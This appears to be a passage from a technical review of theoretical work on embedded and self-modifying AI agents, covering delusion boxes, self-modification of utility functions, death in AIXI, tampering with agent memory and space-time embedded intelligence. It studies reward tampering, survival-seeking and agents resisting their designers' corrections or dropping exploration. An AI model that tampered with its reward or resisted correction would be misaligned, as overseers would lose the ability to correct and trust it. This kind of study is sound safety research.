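- Only two programs are possible. Suppose the environment could also install a third, which does nothing except tell the box to output 1. The reward agent would lose nothing by becoming that program. For the survival agent, the same change is death.
- The observation has room for everything the inner environment outputs, including the true reward. The agent can overwrite its reward and still see threats coming. If there were less room, it would have to give up some of its view of the world to get its reward.
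- The agent has a delusion box. Without one it would have to earn its reward in the world, and intact code would not guarantee a reward of 1.
- The agent knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that the learning agent behaves similarly and matches the optimal one in the limit. But they don't prove it, and Statement 5 is a reason for doubt, because an agent that stops exploring may never learn where the dangers are.

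They nevertheless conclude in general that real-world reward agents with access to a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. The first condition makes "precisely" hard to defend. The reward agent protects the setting of the box, and it protects its own code only as far as the setting depends on that code. This weaker conclusion is still uncomfortable for a designer, since the agent no longer has any reason to do the task it was supposed to be rewarded for.

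The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents resemble survival agents less closely, because they cannot see threats while using the box. The goal-seeker might first find a safe state in the inner environment, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box long enough to satisfy its goal. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous. For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that passes on the real observations, which are hard to predict, so the agent again has reason to keep its code. But it has to observe the world to stay alive, and doing so causes prediction errors.

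Statement 7 holds that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. The argument uses a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent that gets utility 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. If a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, then the surprise-seeker needs intact code to be surprised. Intact code isn't enough, however. An agent in a sealed bunker may keep its code forever and never see anything new. The survival agent could stay there indefinitely, whereas the surprise-seeker has to come out, though the threat of modification makes it more cautious about where it goes. (If the bunker contained a detuned television, the surprise-seeker could stay after all, so the argument inherits the difficulty with noise.)

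### Three ways to value a change of code

Everitt, Filan and colleagues returned to agents that modify only themselves in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action contains an ordinary "world action" and either a policy or a utility function to use from the next step onwards. The agent can make any such change at any time, and its behaviour depends on how its value function treats the change.

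Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that good play is worth 0.5 per step and aimless play 0.1, and that the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, so that a constant utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. The three value functions then give the following results if the agent makes one last good move as it submits the command:

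| Value function | Which utility function judges the future? | Whose future actions does it predict? | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of replacing it with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The current policy's (the future policy's would give the same result) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current policy's | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future policy's | 5 | 1.4 |

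The hedonistic agent submits the command because its future self will then judge every position to be perfect. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility. It thus becomes a survival agent even without a delusion box. In a more benign case, the agent doesn't care whether anybody switches it off.

The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. Changes to that policy therefore seem to have no consequences, so the agent is indifferent to them and may ruin itself by accident. Agents built on the dualist framework are typically ignorant in this way.

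The realistic agent does not change its utility function. It predicts that the change would make its successor play aimlessly, and it counts that as a loss because it still values winning. The figure of 1.4 is 0.5 for the current move plus 0.9 × 1 for the aimless play that follows.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent could adopt a policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the original one, and an optimal agent won't do it. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break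 ties. It still allows harmless rewrites, such as the faster program the survival agent would have counted as death. It does not cover how a policy would act in situations the agent never reaches.

From this they conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates a modification's effects and judges them by the current utility function. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a stricter test, under which an agent approves a modification only if it can find a proof in favour of the modification.

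The modifiable agent of 2011 is already realistic in this sense, since its formula predicts the actions of the returned code $c$ and evaluates the results with the original $u$, but it accepts the Simpleton Gambit. The two results are compatible because Everitt and colleagues assume "modification independence", which says that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next cannot depend on changes to its code. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. An environment that reads the code and rewards a particular program violates it, so their theorem doesn't cover environments that can read the code, whether or not they can also change it. When a realistic agent accepts a genuine gambit, it chooses correctly by its own utility function, which ranks the reward above everything the agent could have achieved with its intelligence.

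The theorem has other limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only if the agent knows in advance what each modification would do. The agent can still tamper with its observations, so a realistic reward agent would use a delusion box. Preserving the utility function is also desirable only if that function was right to begin with. If the designers made an error, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn better values by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove any exploration they built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

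### Death as missing probability

In all these models, some program is running after every change. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defined death as the end of the interaction itself. They found the definition already present in AIXI, whose probabilities for the next percept (an observation and its reward) can fall short of 1 because some candidate programs halt. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. In an environment $\mu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, it is

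$$L_\mu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha),$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible percepts. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because a policy needs a history that ends in a percept.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. This is because expected value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and leaving a possibility out of the sum has the same effect as including it with a reward of 0. AIXI thus behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify one.

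This makes its attitude to death depend on the reward scale. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can stay where it is and receive an average reward of 0.7 per step, or jump off a cliff and certainly die. If the weights on future steps add up to 1, staying is worth 0.7 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, staying is worth −0.3. Jumping is still worth 0, because there are no rewards after death to subtract from, so the agent jumps.

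In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, because it raises the value of every course of action equally. This can fail when the agent can die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain, immediate death if any other action has a positive value, while an agent with negative rewards seeks it. A self-preserving agent may still accept some risk of death if the reward is good enough. Designers can prevent a constant from changing decisions by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others.

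Statement 6 depends on the reward scale in the same way. The simpleton's reward of 0 deters the agent only because 0 is the lowest possible reward. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, the delusion box could give the agent at most 0, which the simpleton also gets, so the reward agent would be indifferent between keeping its code and losing it.

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and Martin and colleagues show that survival biases the estimate. Suppose two environments differ only in that crossing a certain bridge kills the agent 10% of the time in one and never in the other. Each time the agent crosses and survives, the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one is multiplied by 0.9, so after 20 crossings it is about an eighth of what it was. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and the agent never observes that. As it continues to survive,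 its estimate of the probability of death on the path it follows goes to zero, even if the path is dangerous. An agent that never steps onto the bridge gets no such evidence and may go on believing that the bridge could kill it.

Unlike AIXI, which becomes too bold because its history contains only survivals, the survival agent in $q_A$ becomes too timid. The environment restores the agent's code after it is deleted, and the agent's history records the deletion, so the agent learns from its own death.

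Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward scale as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level, and its designers wouldn't have to specify or enforce a tripwire. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe means of self-destruction is a significant design problem. Their proof that agents with negative rewards seek death also assumes that the agent already knows which actions are fatal. A learning agent that tried an unreliable method and survived would think that method less likely to be fatal, by the same reasoning as in the bridge example.

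## Agents whose memory the environment can change

Every agent so far has had a correct record of its past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment change this record in any way, but not the agent's code. The change might be accidental, such as amnesia after a car crash, or made by an adversary.

The memory starts out empty, and each output of the environment replaces it: $m_{t+1}:=o_t$. Orseau and Ring first assume that the memory has the form of an interaction history, called the visible history. An environment that leaves past entries intact adds one action–observation pair at each step, but the environment can return any history. The agent doesn't consider that its memory may have been altered, just as people rarely suspect this of their own, and it uses the visible history in the standard planning formula.

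### When an agent can prove a memory false

Orseau and Ring define four properties of a visible history:

- It is true if it contains exactly $t-1$ pairs at every step $t$, and if each memory is the beginning of the next one. Old pairs then never change, and the list grows by one pair at a time.
- It is counterfeit if it is not true.
- It is policy-consistent (they write "$\pi$-consistent") if every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would have chosen, given the recorded observations before it.
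- It is watch-consistent if it contains as many pairs as there have been interactions. An agent can check this only if it has a reliable clock outside the memory.

Taken literally, the definition of a "true" history would be met even if the environment added one pair per step but recorded the wrong action each time. The proofs make sense only if a true history also records the actions the agent took, which is surely what Orseau and Ring meant.

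An agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit (Theorem 1). It checks whether each action in its memory is the one its policy would have chosen at that point. Suppose the policy is to play 0 at the first step and afterwards to repeat the last observation. The agent plays 0 and sees 1, plays 1 and sees 1, then plays 1 and sees 0. If the environment changes the first observation in memory to 0, the agent can tell, because its policy would have played 0 next and the recorded action is 1. The agent can't detect a change to the last observation, because its memory contains no later action to check.

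Theorem 2 exploits that weakness over and over. It states that an agent can have a policy-consistent history whose length is proportional to the time elapsed, although the number of modifications has also grown in proportion to the time. (The paper writes this number as $O(t)$, which strictly is only an upper bound, but the construction gives real proportionality.) The construction uses a constant $N>2$. With $N=4$ and a memory of $k-1$ pairs, it goes as follows:

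1. For four interactions, the environment adds pairs honestly, so the memory grows to $k+3$ pairs.
2. At the next interaction, it deletes the last pair and changes the observation in the pair before it. The memory now has $k+2$ pairs.
3. It starts again from step 1.

The memory starts empty, and its length rises to 4, falls to 3, rises to 7, falls to 6, and so on. Each cycle takes five interactions, including the one in which the environment makes the cut, and adds three pairs. After 100 interactions, the agent remembers 60 of them, and the environment has modified its memory 20 times. The check from Theorem 1 does not detect these changes, because the agent really chose the remaining actions after the remaining observations, and it chooses its next action in response to the forged observation.

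The environment also gains information about the agent that the agent cannot detect. In each cycle, it obtains the agent's response to one observation, erases the episode from the agent's memory, and then obtains the agent's response to a different observation at the same point.

### Three agents with a reliable clock

A clock defeats this trick, since the agent would notice after five interactions that it remembered only three. It also makes forgery harder in general. Without a clock, an environment can find out how the agent would act after a given history by showing it that history and observing the action. A clock limits the environment to one such test at each history length. To change an old observation, the environment also has to write down the action the agent would have taken had it seen the forged version, so it has to predict that action.

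Whether it can depends on the agent. Orseau and Ring compare three of their standard agents in Statements 1 to 3, which they support with arguments rather than full proofs.

The prediction-seeking agent is easy to fool. Consider one world where the recorded observation is always 0 and another where it is always 1. In either world the agent makes only finitely many prediction errors, and Orseau and Ring take its behaviour from some step $T$ onwards to be computable. An environment can therefore contain a list of what the agent would do in each world up to step $T$, plus a program for everything after that. Such an environment exists even if nobody could work out the list. This environment behaves like the world of zeros for $T$ steps and then swaps the memory at every step. The agent remembers a history of zeros, then a history of ones that is one step longer, then zeros again. Each history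 has the right length and contains exactly the actions the agent would have taken in that world. The agent never finds anything wrong, because it only ever has one history and can't compare it with the other.

Statement 2 extends this to the reward-maximising agent, which stops exploring in some environments and settles into computable behaviour. Adding exploration may not help, because the agent still has to maximise reward on an ever larger fraction of its steps, and if the environment can predict those steps, it can change the agent's memory on them. Encrypting the history doesn't help much either, because the agent can only encrypt its memory if the environment gives it a way to write to that memory, and many environments don't.

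According to Statement 3, no environment can modify the knowledge-seeking agent's history infinitely often while keeping that history both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. The argument is by contradiction. If the agent's actions were predictable, two environments could respond identically to the predicted action and differently to some other action. The agent would never try the other action, so it would never tell the two environments apart. This would contradict Orseau's proof that its behaviour converges to the optimum. The agent's actions must therefore be unpredictable, which prevents the environment from faking them.

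Orseau and Ring note that one would still have to show that an environment can't turn the real history into a different consistent one by some mechanical transformation, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. (That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same.) The argument also seems to leave a gap, because it rules out only predicting every action. Infinitely many modifications require correct predictions at infinitely many steps, which need not be all of them. Statement 3 is plausible but the weakest of the three.

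Orseau and Ring suggest that changing an advanced system's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that hiding how a memory works can only delay people who want to hack it, even if the memory is in a brain.

### Environments that defeat every fixed policy

AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage in the standard model. Theorem 3 shows that determinism can be a disadvantage once the environment controls the memory. From here on, the memory can have any content and need not have the form of a history.

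The environment in the proof uses two memory states, $o_0$ with reward 0 and $o_1$ with reward 1. It returns $o_0$ at the first two steps and records the agent's action $a_2$ at the second. At every later step it returns $o_0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$, and $o_1$ otherwise.

A deterministic agent chooses $a_2$ because its memory is $o_0$. At step 3 its memory is $o_0$ again, so it chooses $a_2$ again, gets no reward, and finds itself with memory $o_0$ at step 4. It earns nothing forever. An agent that picks uniformly at random from a set $A$ of actions repeats $a_2$ with probability $1/|A|$, and earns a reward the rest of the time. Its long-run average is

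$$\Pr(a_t\neq a_2)=1-\frac{1}{|A|}.$$

The paper gives this average as $1/|A|$, which is the probability of failing. The correct average is $1 - 1/|A|$, and the two are equal only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the correct average is 0.9, while the paper's formula gives 0.1. The theorem still holds with the correct average, and is stronger, because the random agent's lead approaches the maximum possible reward as the number of actions grows.

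The uniform policy is not the best one here. With two actions, an agent could play the first with probability 0.9 whenever its memory is $o_0$, and always play the second when its memory is $o_1$. Then $a_2$ is the first action with probability 0.9. When it is, the agent eventually plays the second action, reaches $o_1$, and collects a reward at every later step. Its expected long-run average reward is about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the uniform policy. Raising 0.9 towards 1 brings the average arbitrarily close to 1, but at exactly 1 the policy is deterministic at $o_0$ and gets no reward.

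The randomness has to be genuine, because a pseudo-random generator computes its output from a stored seed, and if the seed is in the memory, the environment resets it along with everything else. A reliable clock could replace the randomness, since a deterministic agent could then play one action at step 2 and a different one at every later step.

Orseau and Ring compare their theorem to a 1994 result about agents that see only part of the world's state. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The action that earns $R$ is different in the two states. With $R=1$ and a discount of 0.9 per step, an agent that always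 takes the same action gets a total of at best −8, and one that tosses a coin expects 0. Alternating between the actions gets at least 8, but the agent must remember which action comes next. An agent that could see the state would get 10, so randomising makes up for only part of what the agent loses by not seeing it.

Randomising can also make the check in Theorem 1 ineffective, a drawback these examples don't include. The check works because a deterministic policy allows only one action after each history. Under a uniform random policy, every sequence of actions is possible, so no recorded action can reveal a forgery. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its own history.

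### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had met the same problem without any tampering. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home (payoff 4). The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

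If he uses a fixed rule, he either always exits and gets 0, or always continues and gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, he expects

$$p^2+4p(1-p)=4p-3p^2,$$

which is largest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a coin gives him 1.25.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision problem absent-minded if the decision maker can pass through two indistinguishable points on a single path. They show that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed rule only in problems of this kind, so ordinary forgetting isn't enough. They credit this result to a 1957 paper by Isbell. The environment in Theorem 3 is absent-minded in this sense because the memory $o_0$ recurs within one lifetime. The result also explains why a clock removes the need for randomness, since an agent that always knows the time never passes through two points it can't tell apart.

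The driver may also want to abandon his plan after choosing it, even though he has learned nothing he didn't know in the bar. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided always to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, while his plan is worth only 1.

The same thing happens with the best random plan, which is to continue with probability $p=2/3$. A driver following this plan who finds himself at an intersection is at the first one with probability 3/5, because he reaches the second only two thirds as often. If he now picks the best $p$ for the rest of the drive, he chooses 1/3 instead of 2/3. Only with $p=4/9$ would he reconsider and choose the same value again, and when he plans at the bar, that value has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the original plan.

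Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. In their view, the driver at an intersection controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. He then has no reason to depart from the best plan. If he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection and is at the first with probability 3/5, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5.

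Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that this was the only correct reading. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they reviewed the replies to their paper and found that most of the proposed frameworks supported the plan made in the bar, while one supported $p=4/9$. They wrote that they were still confused about the resolution. More recent work mostly evaluates choices from the bar, before the drive. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that an agent should judge an action by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game starts, even though the agent controls only the present action. This has a technical advantage, because an agent that evaluates its options on the spot needs beliefs about where it is even in situations its strategy never reaches, where it has nothing to base them on.

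But the best plan can be very hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) reports that even approximating it is hard, and uses a weaker standard, under which each action must be the best one given all the others. To check whether its strategy meets this standard, an agent needs a rule for estimating where it is from what it can see. Orseau and Ring also needed such a rule.

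### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring's last agent knows that the environment can alter its memory. It doesn't know its past actions or even what time it is. Because of Theorem 3 they allow it a random policy $\tilde\pi(a\mid m)$, the probability of action $a$ when the memory is $m$. They also let the environment $\nu$ be random. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value at the start, when the memory is empty:

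$$V^{\tilde\pi}(\lambda):=\sum_{\nu}\rho(\nu)\,V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}(\lambda),$$

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}(ao_{<t}):=\sum_{a_t}\tilde\pi(a_t\mid m=o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\nu(o_t\mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(o_t)+V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}(ao_{1:t})\Big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the empty memory. The environment's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened, while the policy gets only the latest memory.

This definition chooses the best policy in advance, like the plan made in the bar, without considering how likely the agent is to be at any particular point. Orseau and Ring found it uninformative because an agent that wakes up with memory $m$ must know which environments are likely to have produced $m$ to decide what to do.

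Calculating this leads to an infinite regress. To choose an action now, the agent has to simulate what it would do after receiving its next memory. But the simulated agent won't remember the present moment, so it has to consider every earlier state it could have come from and what it would have done in each. Those decisions depended in turn on simulations of the future. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past, so it only has to reason forwards.

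The driver faces a simpler version of the same difficulty. His chance of being at the first intersection is $1/(1+p)$, which depends on the policy he is trying to choose. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that standard decision theory assumes that the possible states of the world don't depend on the decision maker's action, but "being at the second intersection" clearly does.

Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that takes no actions and merely has to say how probable its memory is. Their first thought was roughly $2^{-K(m)}$, so that simpler memories are more probable. They then built up a definition from the environments that could produce $m$. For deterministic environments it is

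$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m):=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t,\qquad \Gamma:=\sum_t\gamma_t .$$

$U(q)_t$ is the memory that environment $q$ produces at step $t$. An environment's score is the sum of the discounts $\gamma_t$ over every step $t$ at which it outputs the memory $m$. The agent can use this score without knowing the time. For a random environment $\nu$, the score is the sum over all steps $t$ of $\gamma_t$ times the probability that $\nu$ outputs $m$ at step $t$, whatever came before.

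An environment that always outputs $m$ gives $m$ probability 1. One that runs through all possible memories without repeating any gives the memory at step $T$ a probability of $\gamma_T/\Gamma$. The formula needs a discount because probability cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many steps, but the discount favours early memories. If an environment alternates between memories A and B, starting with A, and the weights halve at each step, then A gets probability 2/3 and B gets 1/3, although they occur equally often.

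Once the agent acts, its memory also depends on its past actions, and this brings back the regress. Orseau and Ring stop it by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m):=\sum_{t,\ a_{1:t},\ q\,:\ q(a_{1:t})_t=m} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^t}.$$

All $|A|^t$ sequences of length $t$ are equally probable. In effect, the agent assumes that it has acted at random until now. Its policy no longer appears in the estimate of its past, so the calculation ends. According to the paper, this probability can be used to write equations for the optimal policy that resemble AIXI's.

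The assumption is false for any agent that has been acting sensibly, and making it can lower the agent's payoff. A driver who assumes that he chose by coin toss believes he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3, whatever his plan (ignoring the discount). Suppose, like Aumann and his co-authors, he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Exiting now is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth $3-2p$, so the only random plan he has no wish to change is $p=5/6$. That plan is worth 1.25 from the bar, while correct beliefs would have supported the plan worth 4/3. The loss is small here, but the example has only two decisions.

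### Copycat, static and print-ones

Orseau and Ring apply the formula to three environments with two actions, 0 and 1. In the copycat environment, the agent's memory is the list of its actions so far. A static environment always returns the same memory. The print-ones environment returns a string of $t$ ones at step $t$.

The paper compares how much each environment contributes to the probability of two memories of length $L$. If the memory is a random string with no shorter description, the copycat contributes $w_{cc}\,2^{-L}\gamma_L$, where $w_{cc}$ is its prior weight, because only one of the $2^L$ action sequences produces the string, and only at step $L$. The static environment contributes about $2^{-L}$ because its program has to contain the string. The print-ones environment cannot produce the string.

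If the memory is $L$ ones, the copycat contributes the same amount as before. The static environment now needs only a short program, so it contributes about $2^{-K(L)}$. Print-ones contributes its prior weight times $\gamma_L$.

For $L=100$, suppose that the number 100 takes 10 bits to describe. Leaving out constant factors, the contributions under two different discounts are:

| Environment | Random string, $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ | Random string, $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$ | 100 ones, $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ | 100 ones, $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$ |
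|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $2^{-200}$ | $2^{-110}$ | $2^{-200}$ | $2^{-110}$ |
| Static | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-10}$ |
| Print-ones | 0 | 0 | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-10}$ |

The copycat environment gets little weight even though it is very simple. Suppose an agent is in the copycat environment and has made 100 random choices, which its memory records perfectly. It still considers a static environment $2^{100}$ times as likely under the halving discount, and about a thousand times as likely under the slower discount. The 100-bit string lowers the weight of both environments by a factor of $2^{100}$, in the copycat because the agent had to choose those bits at random, and in the static environment because the program has to contain them. The copycat's weight is also discounted for the time the choices took. The agent won't correct its mistake at the next step, because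 its memory will then have 101 bits and it will have forgotten the 100-bit version. A static environment with the longer string will again seem more likely.

This is less harmful than it looks, because static environments, where the agent's actions make no difference, add the same amount to the value of every action and so can't affect its choice. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) makes a similar point about its own model, in which an agent can ignore the bit strings whose utility it cannot influence, even if they are the majority. The choice depends on the relative weights of environments that respond to actions, and these also depend on the discount.

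### Is there one right probability?

The last two columns of the table differ only in the discount, and the weight of print-ones changes by a factor of $2^{90}$. Orseau and Ring said the discount could well be chosen differently. They were drawn to $2^{-K(t)}$, which comes as close as possible to treating all times equally. They also considered counting only the first time an environment produces a memory, which would remove the need for a discount, but they weren't sure this would reflect the memory's real probability. They concluded that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities, and thought this might be the deepest insight in their paper.

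Leuenberger found an answer for a related case. He treats a whole life as a sequence of "mind-states" printed by a universal machine running a random program. The agent knows its present state $a$ but not its position in the sequence, and Leuenberger gives the positions a universal prior as well. The probability of finding oneself in state $a$ then equals, up to a constant factor, the probability that a random program prints $a$ and stops, or about $2^{-K(a)}$. The proof joins a program for the sequence and a program for the position into one program that prints the state. It also turns any program that prints the state back into such a pair, adding only a fixed number of bits.

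Leuenberger's formula has the same form as Orseau and Ring's for the passive agent, with the universal prior as the discount. It leads back to their first guess of $2^{-K(m)}$, which makes that guess look less arbitrary. But Leuenberger warns that the cases differ, since Orseau and Ring's agent is unsure of the time because something may have altered its memory. His formula also has no actions, only sequences that a program has already determined, so the regress doesn't arise.

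Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, went further by doing without an external world. He starts from the observer's state, a string of bits containing everything the observer remembers and perceives, and postulates that algorithmic probability determines the objective chance of each possible next state. The postulate uses a countable set of distributions that agree with one another only in the long run. In *Mind before matter* (2018), the chance of the next state depends on all the earlier states, including any the observer has forgotten, so an agent with an altered memory couldn't calculate it. According to *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the bit-string model behind the theory still has to be improved.

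## Agents computed by the environment: the space-time embedded definition

In the memory model, the agent's code was still safe and an outside machine still ran it. Orseau and Ring removed both protections in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They started with a well-protected agent that had limited time and memory, moved its code into the environment, and then removed the outside machine. These steps make some symbols unnecessary, so the last equation is shorter than the first.

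### A bounded agent that rewrites itself

The starting point combines Legg and Hutter's intelligence score with bounded optimality. An outside machine runs the agent's program for $\tilde t$ elementary steps per interaction. The program has $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must hold its code and anything it has to remember.

Both limits already appear in AIXItl, which Hutter defined in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. In every cycle, AIXItl runs each program within the limits that provably does not overrate itself, and uses the output of the one with the highest rating. Running them all can take on the order of $2^{\tilde l}\cdot\tilde t$ steps, so AIXItl needs far more time than it allows each program. Orseau and Ring's definition compares the programs only once, before the interaction begins, and the selected program then runs alone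 within the limits.

At step $t$ the program $\pi_t$ receives the latest observation and outputs an action $a_t$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. If $\pi_t$ runs out of time or memory, the machine substitutes default values. The program doesn't receive the earlier history, so it can keep information only by writing it into $\pi_{t+1}$. A chess program that counts its wins might contain the line "wins = 3". After another win, it outputs a copy of itself with that line changed to "wins = 4".

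The value of a program is

$$V(\pi_t,ao_{<t}) := \sum_{\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle}\pi_t(\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(ao_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},ao_{1:t})\Big].$$

The first sum averages over what the program may output and the second over what the environment may return. The bracket adds the utility of this step to the value of continuing with the new program. The optimal agent is the $\pi_1$ with the highest value when the history is empty. As in the fully modifiable agent's formula, $V$ contains no maximum, so the calculation uses whatever program succeeds $\pi_1$, even a poor one.

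No algorithm can compute this definition, because $\rho$ is a universal prior. But only finitely many programs have at most $\tilde l$ bits, so at least one of them is the best, and it is an ordinary program that runs within the limits.

### The environment returns the next program

In that definition, the environment receives only actions and cannot read or change the agent's program. The space-embedded agent's code and memory are inside the environment, which can change both. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code, and Orseau and Ring set aside limits on time and memory for the moment.

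The agent's output now consists of an ordinary action $a'_t$ and a candidate $\pi'_{t+1}$ for the next program. The environment returns an ordinary observation $o'_t$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will actually run, which may be different from the candidate:

$$V(\pi_t,ao_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t=\langle a'_t,\pi'_{t+1}\rangle}\pi_t(a_t\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o_t=\langle o'_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle}\rho(o_t\mid ao_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(ao_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},ao_{1:t})\Big].$$

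Ring and Orseau's fully modifiable agent started with one particular formula and a correct history. Here the initial code can be any program, and its only information about the past is what the environment has left in its bits.

The equation never uses $a'_t$ or $\pi'_{t+1}$ by itself. The environment responds to the whole output $a_t$, and the utility function also takes $a_t$ whole. Observations don't need a separate channel either, because the environment can write them straight into the next program. A thermometer reading of 12 degrees can arrive as the number 12 in one of the program's memory cells. So one can treat everything the agent outputs as a candidate program $\pi'$, and everything the environment outputs as a program $\pi$. With these names the equation becomes

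$$V(\pi_t,\pi\pi'_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi\pi'_{1:t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},\pi\pi'_{1:t})\Big],$$

where $\pi\pi'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of programs and candidates so far. Actions and observations have disappeared as separate symbols. The agent can still move a robot arm, but the command is now a pattern in the bits it hands over, which the environment reads and acts on.

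A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot do so even in principle. One could give a Gödel machine a protocol through which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is an improvement, but that would cover only the changes the machine accepts. The environment here can replace the agent's code without the agent's approval, or punish one particular program.

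### The environment runs the program

The space-embedded agent's result is always ready before the environment's next step, even if its code describes something no computer can calculate, as AIXI's does. Bringing back $\tilde t$ could prevent this, but Orseau and Ring instead removed the outside computer and made the agent's computation part of what the environment does. This goes further than having one machine simulate the agent and the environment side by side.

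In the last equation, the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ stands for the work of the outside computer, which takes the string $\pi_t$, executes it, and produces the candidate $\pi'_t$ with some probability. The new definition replaces this factor with the probability $\rho'$ that the environment itself turns the present bits into that candidate:

$$V(\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) := \sum_{\pi'_t}\rho'(\pi'_t\mid\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi\pi'_{1:t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})\Big].$$

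The program $\pi_t$, previously a function that produced outputs, is now part of the data from which the environment produces the next state, so it appears to the right of the conditioning bar.

Both probabilities now describe the environment, so one can multiply them. If the environment computes a certain candidate with probability 0.8 and then leaves it unaltered with probability 0.9, the probability of both is 0.72. There is also no longer any reason to distinguish the candidate from the program that replaces it, because they are just two successive states of the same bits. Orseau and Ring merge each pair into a single state (they call the renaming loose, since it turns two steps into one) and arrive at

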